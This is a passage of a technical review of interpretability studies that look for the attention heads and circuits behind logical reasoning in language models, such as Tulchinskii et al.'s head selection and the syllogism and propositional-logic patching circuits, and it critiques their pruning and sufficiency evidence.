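A head that works only because of quirks in ProntoQA-OOD should fail on other datasets. For each of two models, Tulchinskii and colleagues took five heads that had reached the top ten in various setups and tested them on two other datasets without selecting again. PARARULE Plus has true/false questions about people, with premises such as "Harry is strong" and "Strong people are smart". Extended-Multi-LogiEval has yes/no questions about everyday situations. The researchers made it by using GPT-4o to expand an existing dataset from ten examples per logical scheme to 100, half of them with the answer "yes". The table gives the range of accuracies over four reasoning depths for some of the heads, where (22, 9) means head 9 in layer 22.

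| Model and head | PARARULE Plus | Extended-Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, (22, 9) | 71–80% | 24–45% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, (20, 6) | 53–61% | 55–61% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, own answers | 62–65% | 48–51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, (22, 26) | 55–74% | 51–54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, (22, 24) | 61–66% | 55–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, (21, 12) | 45–52% | 57–77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, (22, 16) | 24–34% | 47–53% |
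| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, own answers | 45–52% | 48–52% |

Head (22, 24) of the DeepSeek model transfers to both datasets. Head (22, 26) also beats the model at every depth of both, but this is easy on Extended-Multi-LogiEval, where the model performs at about chance level and the head barely better. No single head in the Qwen model beats it at every depth of both datasets. Head (22, 9) beats it at every depth of PARARULE Plus, and head (20, 6) at every depth of Extended-Multi-LogiEval. Picking out the successful heads after seeing these results is again a form of selection, though a much milder one than choosing among a thousand heads.

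Head (22, 9) is right 80% of the time at depth 5 of PARARULE Plus and 24% at depth 1 of Extended-Multi-LogiEval. Reversing its predictions on the second dataset would make them right 76% of the time, so the head distinguishes valid from invalid conclusions on both datasets, but with the sign reversed on one. The reversal may be caused by the change from "true" and "false" to "yes" and "no", which changes the queries. Tulchinskii and colleagues found many such "inverse-logic" heads, mostly in the same layers as the good ones. A ranking by accuracy puts them at the very bottom, so the method leaves out some of the most informative heads.

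The calibration data also affects which heads are selected. For the DeepSeek model, the researchers listed the top five heads on ProntoQA-OOD, on FOLIO (a set of logic problems written by experts) and on a mixture of the two. Only heads (22, 26) and (18, 1) appear on all three lists, and (18, 1) scores just 49–53% on PARARULE Plus. At depth 2 of that dataset, the heads from FOLIO average 59% and those from the mixture 49%, mainly because the mixture's list includes two inverse heads. These results contradict the paper's claim that the mixture gave heads with better average accuracy on PARARULE Plus than either source alone.

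### Predicting an answer without contributing to it

*Think, Align, Select* uses query–key scores to choose among or check answers that a model has proposed after written reasoning. For this purpose, a head's score only has to predict which answers are correct, whether or not the model itself uses that head.

The query–key score alone can't show that the selected heads are responsible for the inference. A head computes its query and key from the residual stream, so the information reflected in the score was already there. If the head is in layer 22, earlier heads and MLP layers may have done the whole deduction, leaving the head only to compare the result with the answer word. Tulchinskii and colleagues report that strong heads usually appear after the first third of the layers, and suggest that the earlier layers can't yet provide the abstractions that reasoning requires. On that view, the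 components that build the abstractions also take part in the inference, even if their own scores are no better than chance.

Tulchinskii and colleagues also note that the score leaves out the values and the output matrix, which determine what the head passes on. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) compares two heads that attend to the same phrase in a long text. A ranking by attention would put the first head, which gives the phrase 30% of its attention but writes nothing that favors the answer, above the second, which gives it only 8% but raises the answer's logit by 1.3.

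The test used questions whose answer a model has to infer from one sentence in a long text. One ranking of the heads in Qwen3-8B used an older method, which checks whether the token a head attends to most is the one the model produces. Removing the top 50 heads in this ranking lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.337, but removing only the top five raised it to 0.428. When heads were instead ranked by how much each head's output pushes the model towards the answer, removing the top 50 lowered the score to zero.

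Attention weights alone are still useful for selecting heads. A version of Gema and colleagues' method that used only these weights brought the score down to 0.148, and in one of the six models, Gemma-3-27B, it found more damaging heads than the version with outputs. The output-based ranking is also limited, since it counts only what a head adds directly to the answer's logit. In Qwen3-8B, it shared only two of its top ten heads with a ranking by activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore describe the heads they selected as important collectively, not individually.

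Even if a head writes the answer into the residual stream, later layers may not use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the right answer from about 50 candidates in 74% of the cases where the model had answered incorrectly.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions affected the model's count, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count easily, but changing the vectors had little effect. Selecting vectors by how well a probe reads the count from them would therefore pick the final-layer vectors and miss the middle-layer ones, which have more effect on the model's count.

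The nearest parallel to the jompus task comes from true/false judgments. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took an existing truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activity it reads into 16,384 features. They gave the model factual statements and an instruction to answer wrongly. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's logit difference was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. The features that ranked highly only on alignment therefore had some effect, but most affected the model's answer much less than their alignment would suggest. The study tested features at one layer, not heads,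 so the percentages don't carry over to query–key scores.

Tulchinskii and colleagues also leave combinations of heads to future work. In the AND model, for example, neither head needs to predict the answer alone, so both could rank near the middle of the list.

### Removing the selected heads

To test whether the model needs its high-scoring heads, Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of the top 10 or 20 to zero. Ten heads are about 1% of the model's total. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads and averaged the results over seven restarts. They call the model Llama 3.1 8B in the text, but its accuracy before pruning matches the paper's other results for Llama 3 8B base. The rows for depths 3 and 4 come from the paper's appendix and the others from its main text. All figures are accuracies in percent.

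| Puzzles | No pruning | 10 best | 20 best | 10 random | 20 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens, depth 1 | 86.32 | 81.44 | 79.08 | 84.66 ± 2.14 | 81.28 ± 4.26 |
| Depth 2 | 76.36 | 73.40 | 73.89 | 78.04 ± 3.56 | 75.99 ± 3.47 |
| Depth 3 | 66.13 | 70.60 | 58.04 | 67.70 ± 4.67 | 69.97 ± 4.62 |
| Depth 4 | 61.99 | 61.10 | 55.84 | 62.29 ± 3.01 | 62.14 ± 6.38 |
| Depth 1, one distractor | 86.32 | 73.37 | 79.55 | 83.80 ± 2.00 | 81.34 ± 2.74 |
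| Depth 1, five distractors | 61.14 | 64.54 | 64.74 | 60.37 ± 2.39 | 66.49 ± 5.21 |
| All rules, depth 1 | 60.23 | 63.77 | 62.31 | 59.94 ± 1.25 | 57.95 ± 5.20 |
| All rules, depth 2 | 57.91 | 57.55 | 60.03 | 58.42 ± 0.18 | 57.22 ± 7.40 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so it makes sense to express the losses as shares of the margin above 50%. At depth 1 without distractors, that margin is 36.32 points. Removing the 10 best heads lowers accuracy by 4.88 points, or 13% of the margin, compared with 5% of the margin for 10 random heads. When 20 heads are removed, the loss is 20% of the margin for the best heads and 14% for random ones.

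The model kept 87% of its margin with the ten heads removed, and 80% with twenty removed. If the ten heads were the only components responsible for the inference, accuracy should have dropped to about 50%. Tulchinskii and colleagues also take the small drop as a sign that "other parts of the LLM, beyond the selected heads, may contribute to reasoning". In discussing limitations, they write that they "do not state" that their heads are "the only heads responsible for the logical inference within the model". Some of the remaining accuracy could come from heads that take over only when others are missing, so the experiment can't determine how much each component contributes in the intact model.

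The evidence that the selected heads matter more than random ones is weaker than the first row suggests. Zeroing the 10 best heads gives a score 3.2 points below the random average, which is about 1.5 times the spread between restarts. For 20 heads, the difference is well within the spread, and the full results in the appendix give 82.08 instead of 79.08 for the 20 best, against 82.41 for 20 random heads. The random heads are also an imperfect control because they can come from any layer, whereas the selected ones rarely come from the first third, and zeroing heads may do more harm in some layers than in others.

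The best evidence that the model depends on these heads is in the appendix. At depths 3 and 4, removing the 20 best heads reduces the model's margin by about half, while removing 20 random heads does not reduce it on average. The difference at depth 3 is more than two and a half times the spread of the random results, but at depth 4 those results vary so much that the difference could easily be chance. At depth 3, however, removing only the 10 best heads raised accuracy by more than 4 points.

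The unpruned figure in the row with one distractor, 86.32, is the same as in the row without distractors, but elsewhere the paper twice gives 73.98 for this setup. Starting from 86.32, removing the 10 best heads loses 36% of the margin, which would be the largest effect of ten heads. Starting from 73.98, removing them lowers the result by only 0.6 points, and removing 10 random heads raises it by almost 10. The selected heads would still differ from the random ones by 10 points, but the explanation would have to address why random pruning helps.

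Whichever figure is right, the model is more accurate without 20 heads (79.55) than without 10 (73.37). Assuming the larger set contains the smaller, the heads ranked 11 to 20 must have lowered accuracy on balance once the first ten were gone, even though they predict the right answer well. With five distractors, and at depth 1 with all rules, removing even the top ten raises accuracy, by about a third of the margin in each case. With five distractors, removing twenty random heads works at least as well, so that rise may have nothing to do with logic. With all rules, removing random heads brings no such gain.

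Tulchinskii and colleagues suspect a conflict between tasks, such as applying different rules, or reasoning while filtering out irrelevant premises. A simpler possibility is a shift in the model's general preference for "true" or "false". Tiwari and colleagues saw both such a shift and a non-monotonic effect in Gemma. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without making the model more accurate. As they removed more features, the number of flipped answers rose until about 96 features and then fell, because removing the lower-ranked features partly reversed the effect of removing the first ones. In the Llama experiment, measuring accuracy separately for true and false statements would help distinguish a change in preference from a change in reasoning.

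The multiple-choice study found a much larger effect. Zeroing all the heads whose query–key scores beat chance reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to near random, and the study compared this with removing the same number of random heads. This is good evidence that the heads are collectively necessary for answering multiple-choice questions. It doesn't conflict with the small drops on logic puzzles, because the task was different and the heads were chosen by a much looser criterion than being in the top 10 or 20.

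### Selection by attention pattern

Other researchers have looked for reasoning in the attention weights. In an early study, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged attention over all the heads in a layer and used a simple classifier to recover which premises a problem needs and in what order. They corrected their scores for what the classifier could recover from a randomly initialised model. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in plain English, the classifier's corrected score for finding the useful premises from LLaMA 7B's attention fell from 45 with four statements to 9 with 24 (the maximum is 100). The model's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%, so it still solved most problems when the classifier could recover little from its averaged attention about which premises it used.

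Hou and colleagues recognised that a model might encode such information without using it, so they removed heads to test whether it was used. They ran this test only on GPT-2 models trained to find, for example, the third-smallest number in a list, and not on the logic problems. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank greatly reduced accuracy, while removing 40% of those that focused on particular positions had little effect.

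*Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) selects heads by the shape of their attention maps. A diagonal line in a map means the head attends from each token to itself or copies a phrase word by word. Between 7% and 20% of heads met the threshold for diagonal patterns, and a variant based on vertical lines selected 30–40%. Both shares are much larger than the 1% or 2% of heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues removed.

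The researchers strengthened the selected heads' attention between each rule's label, such as "Rule14", and the rule's text, instead of removing the heads. Accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 79.67% to 82.50% in Qwen3-32B and stayed at 76.33% in Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft. The gain shows that changing these heads can help a model reason, but not that the model normally reasons with them. Applying the same change to every head also improved the two 32B models they tested, so the improvement in those models didn't depend on selecting particular heads.

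## Heads found by patching on short logic problems

Patching selects heads by their effect on the answer, so it supports a stronger claim than the query–key score does. The best evidence that small sets of heads carry out logical inference comes from two patching studies of problems a model answers without writing out its steps. Each found a circuit with less than 4% of a model's heads that recovers nearly all of the model's preference for the right answer. In both studies, however, the recovery depends on which other parts of the model the researchers left running.

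### A syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They measured the logit of "C", the right continuation, minus the logit of "B", the middle term that links the premises. They drew the letters at random so that the model couldn't rely on the meaning of the terms. They chose GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, because accuracy on this task rises sharply between the small and medium versions of GPT-2.

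Kim and colleagues inserted clean outputs into two kinds of corrupted prompt. In one, a new letter replaces the second "B", as in "All A are B. All D are C", so the premises no longer connect. This finds heads that respond to the repeated middle term, but not heads that copy "C" to the end of the prompt, because those behave the same with or without the corruption. To find them, Kim and colleagues also replaced every letter in the prompt while still comparing the logits of "C" and "B". Restoring a head that carries "C" then raises the logit difference, and restoring one that carries "B" lowers it.

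When Kim and colleagues broke the link between the premises, head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11) stood out. At the position of "C" in the second premise, this head attends most to the preceding "B". Path patching showed that it depends on four induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Kim and colleagues then used the value and output matrices of 11.10 to calculate how attending to each letter of the alphabet would change the logits of all 26 letters. Attending to a letter strongly lowers that letter's logit, so they named 11.10 the suppression head.

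Replacing all the letters revealed nine "mover" heads, which carry information about the terms to the last position. Three of them copy "C", and a fourth suppresses the middle term, "B". The other five favor "B", the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues kept a head only if the size of its patching score was more than two standard deviations above the mean for all heads. This excludes heads with small effects, even if the effects of many such heads add up.

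According to Kim and colleagues, the model first tends to repeat the opening premise, which would complete "all A are" with "B". Induction heads then detect that "B" occurs twice, head 11.10 suppresses it, and mover heads bring "C" to the end. They describe this as error correction and contrast it with how a human expert would apply rules of inference. This mechanism might also suppress repeated letters in invalid arguments, but they tested only valid ones.

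### The tests of sufficiency and necessity

The 14-head circuit consists of the suppression head, the four induction heads and the nine mover heads. To test whether the circuit is necessary, Kim and colleagues replaced its heads with their average outputs, working from the last layer to the first, and the logit difference fell. To test whether it is sufficient, they kept the other heads at their average outputs and restored the circuit's heads from the first layer to the last. This returned the logit difference to the full model's level. The circuit passed both tests again when they replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All ... are" to "Each ... is".

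The standard for necessity is weak, because it requires only that performance falls, not that it collapses. Full recovery in the sufficiency test is better evidence, because it would be hard to explain if the other 370 heads had a large net effect on these prompts. But individual heads among them could still matter if their effects cancel out or if they duplicate the circuit's work.

If $\mathcal{H}$ means the circuit's heads, as it does in the main text, the appendix formula for the sufficiency test conflicts with the paper's written description, which is probably correct. In the description, heads outside the circuit stay averaged. The formula would instead average only the circuit heads not yet restored and leave every other head running. The last step would then be the whole model, which would trivially recover its own performance. But the circuit failed the same test on other prompts,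 which would be impossible if the last step were the whole model.

Kim and colleagues don't say which prompts they averaged over. If these were syllogisms of the same form, the middle term appeared at the same two positions in all of them. The average output of a head that detects repetition would then still encode that those two letters match. Wang and colleagues chose their averaging prompts to avoid this problem.

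"Sufficient" therefore means that these heads restore the average preference for "C" over "B" when every MLP layer runs normally at every token position and the remaining heads contribute their average outputs. The tests kept or averaged whole heads, not heads at particular positions. The restored preference is also modest, since GPT-2 Medium itself prefers the right letter on only 67% of these syllogisms.

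### False premises and belief bias

Kim and colleagues next replaced the letters with words. In one set of syllogisms the premises were true, as in "All men are humans", and in another at least one premise was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The circuit was necessary for both sets, but sufficient only for the one with true premises. With false premises, restoring the circuit's heads raised the logit difference, but not to the full model's level.

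Since the test removed only attention heads, the shortfall indicates that heads outside the circuit contribute to the answer on these prompts. The full model favors "blond" over "people" more than the circuit alone does, so these heads help the right answer on balance. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' suggestion that such heads encode common beliefs and contaminate the reasoning. A bias towards common belief should favor "people", because pilots really are people. The circuit may instead lack some heads that help to process words, and Kim and colleagues found a noisier pattern of mover heads for words than for letters.

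A second piece of evidence for belief bias comes from changing the subject of the syllogism. The choice between "blond" and "people" shouldn't depend on whether the syllogism is about pilots or some other group. In syllogisms written with letters, changing the subject had almost no average effect on the logit difference. In those written with words, it lowered the logit difference by 0.66 on average, reported as 300% of the original value. That puts the original at about 0.22, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong answer. The effect varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.27. This is good evidence that GPT-2 Medium's answers depend on the content of the words. But the experiment changed the prompt for the whole model, so the effect could come from additional heads, the circuit's own heads or the MLP layers.

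Belief bias also occurs in much larger models. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters whether syllogisms were valid. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered immediately, it recognised every valid syllogism with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. On invalid syllogisms, it was right 98% of the time when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true. They measure the bias as the average of these two gaps, which was 0.35 for this model and 0.21 for Qwen3-14B. Letting the two models reason in writing first reduced it to 0.10 and 0.01, respectively.

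Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's internal vectors at the last token, not in particular heads. They computed a "validity" vector by subtracting the average vector for arguments the model had labeled invalid from the average for those it had labeled valid. They computed a "plausibility" vector the same way, from single statements the model had labeled false or true. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models (1 would mean the same direction). Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector could also change whether the model labeled an argument valid.

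This suggests that the bias in GPT-2 Medium may arise because the model represents "this follows" and "this is true" in overlapping ways, so that the same components handle both, rather than because extra heads interfere with a logic circuit. The vectors are differences between residual stream states, to which every earlier head and MLP layer contributes, so they don't reveal which components produce the overlap. If the bias works this way, a search for separate belief-bias heads might find none.

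### Other forms of syllogism

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever their terms refer to. For each form, they checked whether the circuit was necessary, whether it was sufficient, and whether the full model's logit difference was positive, meaning that the model favored the right answer on average. Four forms met all three criteria.

| Result for the circuit | Number of forms | Forms with "no" or "not" | Model's accuracy |
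|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient, positive logit difference | 4 | 0 | 67–84% |
| Necessary and sufficient, no positive logit difference | 1 | 0 | 43% |
| Necessary only | 5 | 5 | 18–59% |
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 4–24% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient wherever the model is at least 60% accurate. This is true, but the model is 59% accurate on one form, and for that form the circuit is necessary but not sufficient. With 90 prompts per experiment, the standard error of these accuracies is about 5 points, so a one-point difference means little.

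Negation is a better predictor of the circuit's sufficiency than the model's accuracy is. The circuit is sufficient on all five forms without "no" or "not" and on none of the ten that contain either. For example, it is not sufficient for "All A are B. No B are C. Therefore, no A are C", although the model gets this form right more than half the time. Some heads outside the circuit must therefore help with at least some negated arguments, which tests on affirmative syllogisms alone would not reveal.

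### The same mechanism in other models

Kim and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on several other models. They picked each model's suppression head by hand, using its patching score and its position in the overall pattern. These are the models' accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 19 | 2 | 2 | Erratic |
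| Pythia 160M | 0 | 12 | 21 | Erratic |
| Pythia 410M | 99 | 40 | 51 | Similar to GPT-2 Medium |
| Pythia 1B | 30 | 31 | 43 | Similar to GPT-2 Medium |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 81 | 70 | Similar to GPT-2 Medium |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100 | 96 | 90 | Suppression at the last token |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100 | 99 | 90 | Suppression at the last token |

A similar pattern of suppression doesn't guarantee good performance. Pythia 1B has it but prefers the right letter only 30% of the time. The Qwen models perform almost perfectly with a variant in which the suppression happens at the end of the prompt instead of in the second premise. The word results also complicate the idea of belief bias, because three of the four Pythia models did better with false premises than with true ones.

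In the larger versions of GPT-2, individual heads contributed in more complex ways. Kim and colleagues suspect that world knowledge influences these models more, since the largest version did worse with letters and better with words. In GPT-2 Small, which does badly on the task, the pattern of term information was reversed. A version of GPT-2 Medium with extra training on arguments had almost the same pattern as the original, so the mechanism probably comes from the model's initial training.

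### A 13-head circuit for propositional logic

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem that requires the model to choose between two rules. One version has the rules "K or L implies M" and "R implies S" and the facts "K is true", "L is false" and "R is true". The model must determine the truth value of M. A few solved examples in the prompt show it how to write a short proof, which here should start with "K is true".

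The researchers looked mainly at the first token of the proof, "K". To produce it, the model has to find the rule about M, find the facts that bear on it, and choose the one to cite. By their account, when a model gets the "or" version wrong, it always goes wrong at this first token. For most experiments, they paired each prompt with one that asked about S instead, whose proof should start with "R". They scored the model by the logit of "K" minus the logit of "R".

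The researchers found four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. They distinguished the families partly by patching the queries, keys and values separately. The percentages below are shares of a head's attention to the problem itself, excluding its attention to the solved examples.

- Rule-locating heads find the rule whose conclusion is the letter in the question. At that letter, head (19, 11) puts more than 85% of its attention on the matching conclusion.
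- Mover heads carry this information to the colon at the end of the prompt. Patching the values of head (23, 6) had a large effect, but patching its queries or keys did not. It attends to the same place whatever the question, and only the information it finds there changes.
- Fact-processing heads, working at the colon, attend to the relevant fact. Head (26, 12) puts about 60% of its attention on it.
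- Decision heads attend from the colon to the letter that should come next. For head (30, 9), this letter gets about 80%.

The researchers checked these roles partly by swapping the order of the two rules. The answer stays the same, but a head that looks up a rule will find the wrong one if it receives keys from the swapped prompt. As expected, the keys with the largest effects belonged mainly to rule-locating heads. The researchers also patched the point after "K is true", where the proof cites the rule next, and found that the rule-locating and decision heads were involved there too.

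The circuit has 13 heads, about 2% of the model's total. In the sufficiency test, these heads ran normally on the question about M, while all the others were given their outputs from the question about S. The average logit difference was 94% of the normal model's. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, has a comparable circuit of 14 heads that reached 98%.

### What remains without the fact-processing heads

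Hong and colleagues also removed each family from the circuit in turn. They report every result as a ratio $r$ to the intact model's logit difference, but this makes 0 look like the result of having no circuit at all. In fact, when no head responds to the real question, the model prefers "R" as strongly as it normally prefers "K", and $r$ is −1. (The caption for the Gemma results describes this case as "no intervention", but an untouched model would score 1. The Mistral caption correctly describes it as the case where every head has its output from the other prompt.) The full swing is therefore from −1 to 1, and the share that a set of heads recovers is

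$$\frac{r + 1}{2}$$

| Heads that respond to the real question | Gemma-2-9B, $r$ | Share of swing | Mistral-7B, $r$ | Share of swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | 0% | −1.00 | 0% |
| Full circuit | 0.94 | 97% | 0.98 | 99% |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | 1.5% | −1.02 | −1% |
| Circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | 30% | −0.99 | 0.5% |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | 58.5% | −0.25 | 37.5% |
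| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −5.5% | −0.89 | 5.5% |

Hong and colleagues write that removing any one family of heads leaves the circuit with an almost trivial effect, and conclude that all four families are critical. This is convincing for the rule-locating and decision heads. But in Gemma, the circuit without its fact-processing heads still recovers about 58% of the swing and scores the right letter higher on average. Even the mover heads are not quite indispensable in Gemma, though they are in Mistral.

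The metric may explain why the fact-processing heads matter less. The logit difference compares "K" with "R", which belong to different rules. To give "K" a higher logit than "R", the model only needs to find the right rule and promote the letters before "implies". It doesn't need to determine that K is true and L is false, because the metric doesn't include the logit of "L". So the 94% is strong evidence about how the model selects a rule, but weak evidence about how it applies "or".

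To study that step, Hong and colleagues swapped the truth values of the two letters before "implies" and patched individual components. In Mistral, the largest effect of any key at the facts was about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, from a key that two of the fact-processing heads use. This confirms that those heads are sensitive to the facts, but the experiment didn't test whether the circuit alone can choose between "K" and "L".

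The table also doesn't show whether the circuit is complete in Wang and colleagues' sense, because it reports how well the circuit performs without each family of heads but not how well the whole model performs without them. If Gemma could still select the right rule without its four rule-locating heads, for example, other heads would have to be able to locate it.

### What the 94% is conditional on

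In the test on Gemma, the 13 heads responded to the real question at only four token positions, from the letter in the question to the final colon. The more selective test on Mistral let the rule-locating heads respond only at the letter and the other families only at the colon. Two rule-locating heads, one of which also counts as a fact-processing head, were exceptions and could respond at both. In both models, the MLP layers ran freely throughout, because Hong and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, treat them as part of the direct path between heads.

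Patching also left the computation before the letter in the question intact. The two prompts are identical up to that letter, and information flows only forward, so a head's output is the same on both prompts at all earlier positions, and swapping the outputs there changes nothing. The complete model therefore processed the solved examples, the rules and the facts.

Even at the last four positions, the other heads' replacement outputs came from a prompt with the same rules and facts, so they could still carry correct information about both, but they lacked the identity of the letter in the question. "Sufficient" here means that 13 heads can turn that letter into the right first word of a proof, in a model that has already processed everything else. Kim and colleagues' test was more demanding in this respect, because it averaged the other heads at every position.

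Hong and colleagues discuss part of this problem in their appendix, where they call verifying that a reasoning circuit is sufficient "a major open problem". They use "reasoning circuit" only for components that respond to the question and strongly affect the right answer. This excludes any earlier heads and MLP layers that convert words into a usable form or store information at punctuation marks. In Mistral the circuit starts only at layer 9, and they acknowledge that lower layers may already have processed the rules and facts substantially. They did not replace those layers with averages because that could break the circuit completely.

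This definition is reasonable if the aim is to trace the effect of the question. But the paper also makes the much broader claim that only a tiny share of the model's 9 billion parameters is involved in any one problem. An experiment that changes only the question cannot detect components that do the same work for both questions, even if the answer depends heavily on them. For the same reason, it can't establish another of the paper's conclusions, that the model does little with the rules and facts before it reaches the question.

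### Heads that the circuit leaves out

The study reports that several heads outside the two circuits also seem to take part. The researchers found most of these heads when they changed something other than the question.

In Gemma, swapping the order of the rules pointed to head (17, 9) and three of the rule-locating heads, but (17, 9) is not among the 13. Swapping the truth values pointed to head (23, 13), which reliably finds the right fact when the question is about a rule like "R implies S" but not when it is about the "or" rule. Hong and colleagues suspect this inconsistency kept it out of the circuit. Head (27, 15) also had a large effect in that experiment. Hong and colleagues think it may relay information about the facts from earlier heads, but they did not have the resources to check.

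Mistral's attention heads share keys and values in groups of four. Patching one head may have little effect because the others in its group, which may do similar work, preserve the original answer. When the researchers patched whole groups, they found one in layer 9 that they had largely missed, and added two of its heads to the circuit. They left out another group, heads 20 to 23 in layer 15, which also look up the relevant rule, though less accurately. Patching the key these heads share at the rules' positions made the model's predictions worse, even though changing the question had not revealed these heads.

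They excluded one Mistral head, (16, 0), because it gives similar weight to the letter in the question and to the final colon, which didn't fit the description of a mover head. Building circuits from heads with clear roles makes them easier to understand, but it can leave out heads that have real effects but mixed roles.

This is consistent with the 94%, because the omitted heads may add little to the choice between "K" and "R" or may duplicate what the circuit does. But the omitted heads are evidence against the claim that nothing outside the 13 heads contributes to solving these problems.

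### Larger and smaller models

Gemma-2-27B has heads that fit the same four families, but its circuit appears more parallel. The fact-processing heads in the 9B model affect the output mainly through the decision heads, while several of those in the 27B model affect it directly. The larger model also has "logical-operator" heads, such as (23, 13) and (23, 31), that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. Replacing one word with the other and patching these heads strongly affects which fact the model cites.

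This last difference may have causes other than model size. The 27B model had to solve problems with both "and" and "or", while Hong and colleagues gave the 9B model only "or" problems, on which it was about 83% accurate. A model given only "or" problems has less need to check which word the rule contains. Limited computing resources also made the analysis of the 27B model less thorough.

They also trained very small transformers on a longer version of the problem. One with three layers, three heads per layer and no MLPs solved it perfectly, but its steps were less cleanly separated. When the question was about the chain of rules without "and" or "or", a linear probe could read the first letter of the proof from the residual stream after two layers with more than 97% accuracy, so the third layer only had to pass it on. For the chain with "and" or "or", the first two layers prepared a partial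 answer and the third completed it.

A single direction in the second layer's output carried information to the third layer about which kind of chain the question concerned. Subtracting it from prompts about the simple chain made the model consistently start the proof for the other chain. Adding it to prompts about the other chain redirected more than 95% of the third layer's attention to the question, but this didn't supply the answer, since on over 90% of prompts the model still did not produce the right letter for the simple chain.

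Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the work to problems that cover 11 rules of propositional logic and take one or two steps of reasoning. A typical prompt assigns truth values to A and B and defines C as "not A or not B", and the model must give the value of C. They grouped heads by attention pattern into those that mark boundaries between parts of the prompt, those that gather information within a part, and those that look up facts. They then replaced the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads of each kind with averages.

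In Qwen3-14B, removing the top 8 fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.24 on one version of the prompts. Removing 16, 32 and 64 reduced it by 0.37, 0.58 and 0.74. Removing up to 64 random heads from outside the three groups made almost no difference. The selected heads matter, but the effect keeps growing well beyond the first dozen, so a circuit of 13 or 14 heads would probably leave out many that contribute to this task.

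The results were less clear in the other two model families. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 8 heads already did most of the damage, and it made little difference which group they came from. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost accuracy even when Chen, Yan and colleagues removed random heads. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 14-head circuit in Mistral-7B, because Hong and colleagues studied the base model on a different task and replaced the other heads' outputs with outputs from a nearly identical prompt instead of averages. Those replacements preserve much of a head's normal output, so they do less damage and make it easier for a small circuit to appear sufficient.

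## Heads that steer written-out deductions

A model that writes out a proof makes a series of choices like the one between "K" and "R", and each depends on the text it has already produced. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the heads responsible for these choices in five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They found that a few heads had most of the control over what the model writes next, but they found no small set of heads that accounted for how the model finds the relevant facts and rules.

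### Three choices in each step

Their prompts contain worked examples followed by a new problem. In one problem, O, M, J and F are true, Rule 2 is "If O then U", Rule 5 is "If M then N", and the question is about N. The model lists the known facts, applies Rule 2 to O and adds U to the list. It then applies Rule 5 to M and gets N. Applying Rule 2 doesn't help answer the question, but the worked examples show the model the order in which to go through the facts.

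To find out where such a proof could go wrong, the researchers fed correct proofs to four models and recorded the probability each model gave to every token. Most tokens were nearly certain because they only followed the format. The uncertain ones came mainly at three points in a step, where the model chooses a premise, decides whether to add another, and chooses a rule. These choices are hard even for the intact models, with Qwen3-8B getting about 65% of steps right and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 50%.

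For each choice, the researchers built pairs of prompts with the same length and structure but different right answers. To change the choice of rule, for example, they moved "If L then N" from Rule 3 to Rule 2, so that a model with the premise L should cite Rule 2. To change the decision to stop, they altered two rules so that the chosen premise was no longer enough by itself. They also changed facts and, in another set of pairs, the order of search in the worked examples. The heads that responded to the order of search had weaker effects and varied more between models.

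They then inserted each head's clean output into the corrupted run, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by their average sufficiency score over the pairs, which they call the average indirect effect. They did this at the last token before the choice, where heads with a large effect count as decision heads, and at the altered words, where they count as reading heads.

### Decision heads and reading heads

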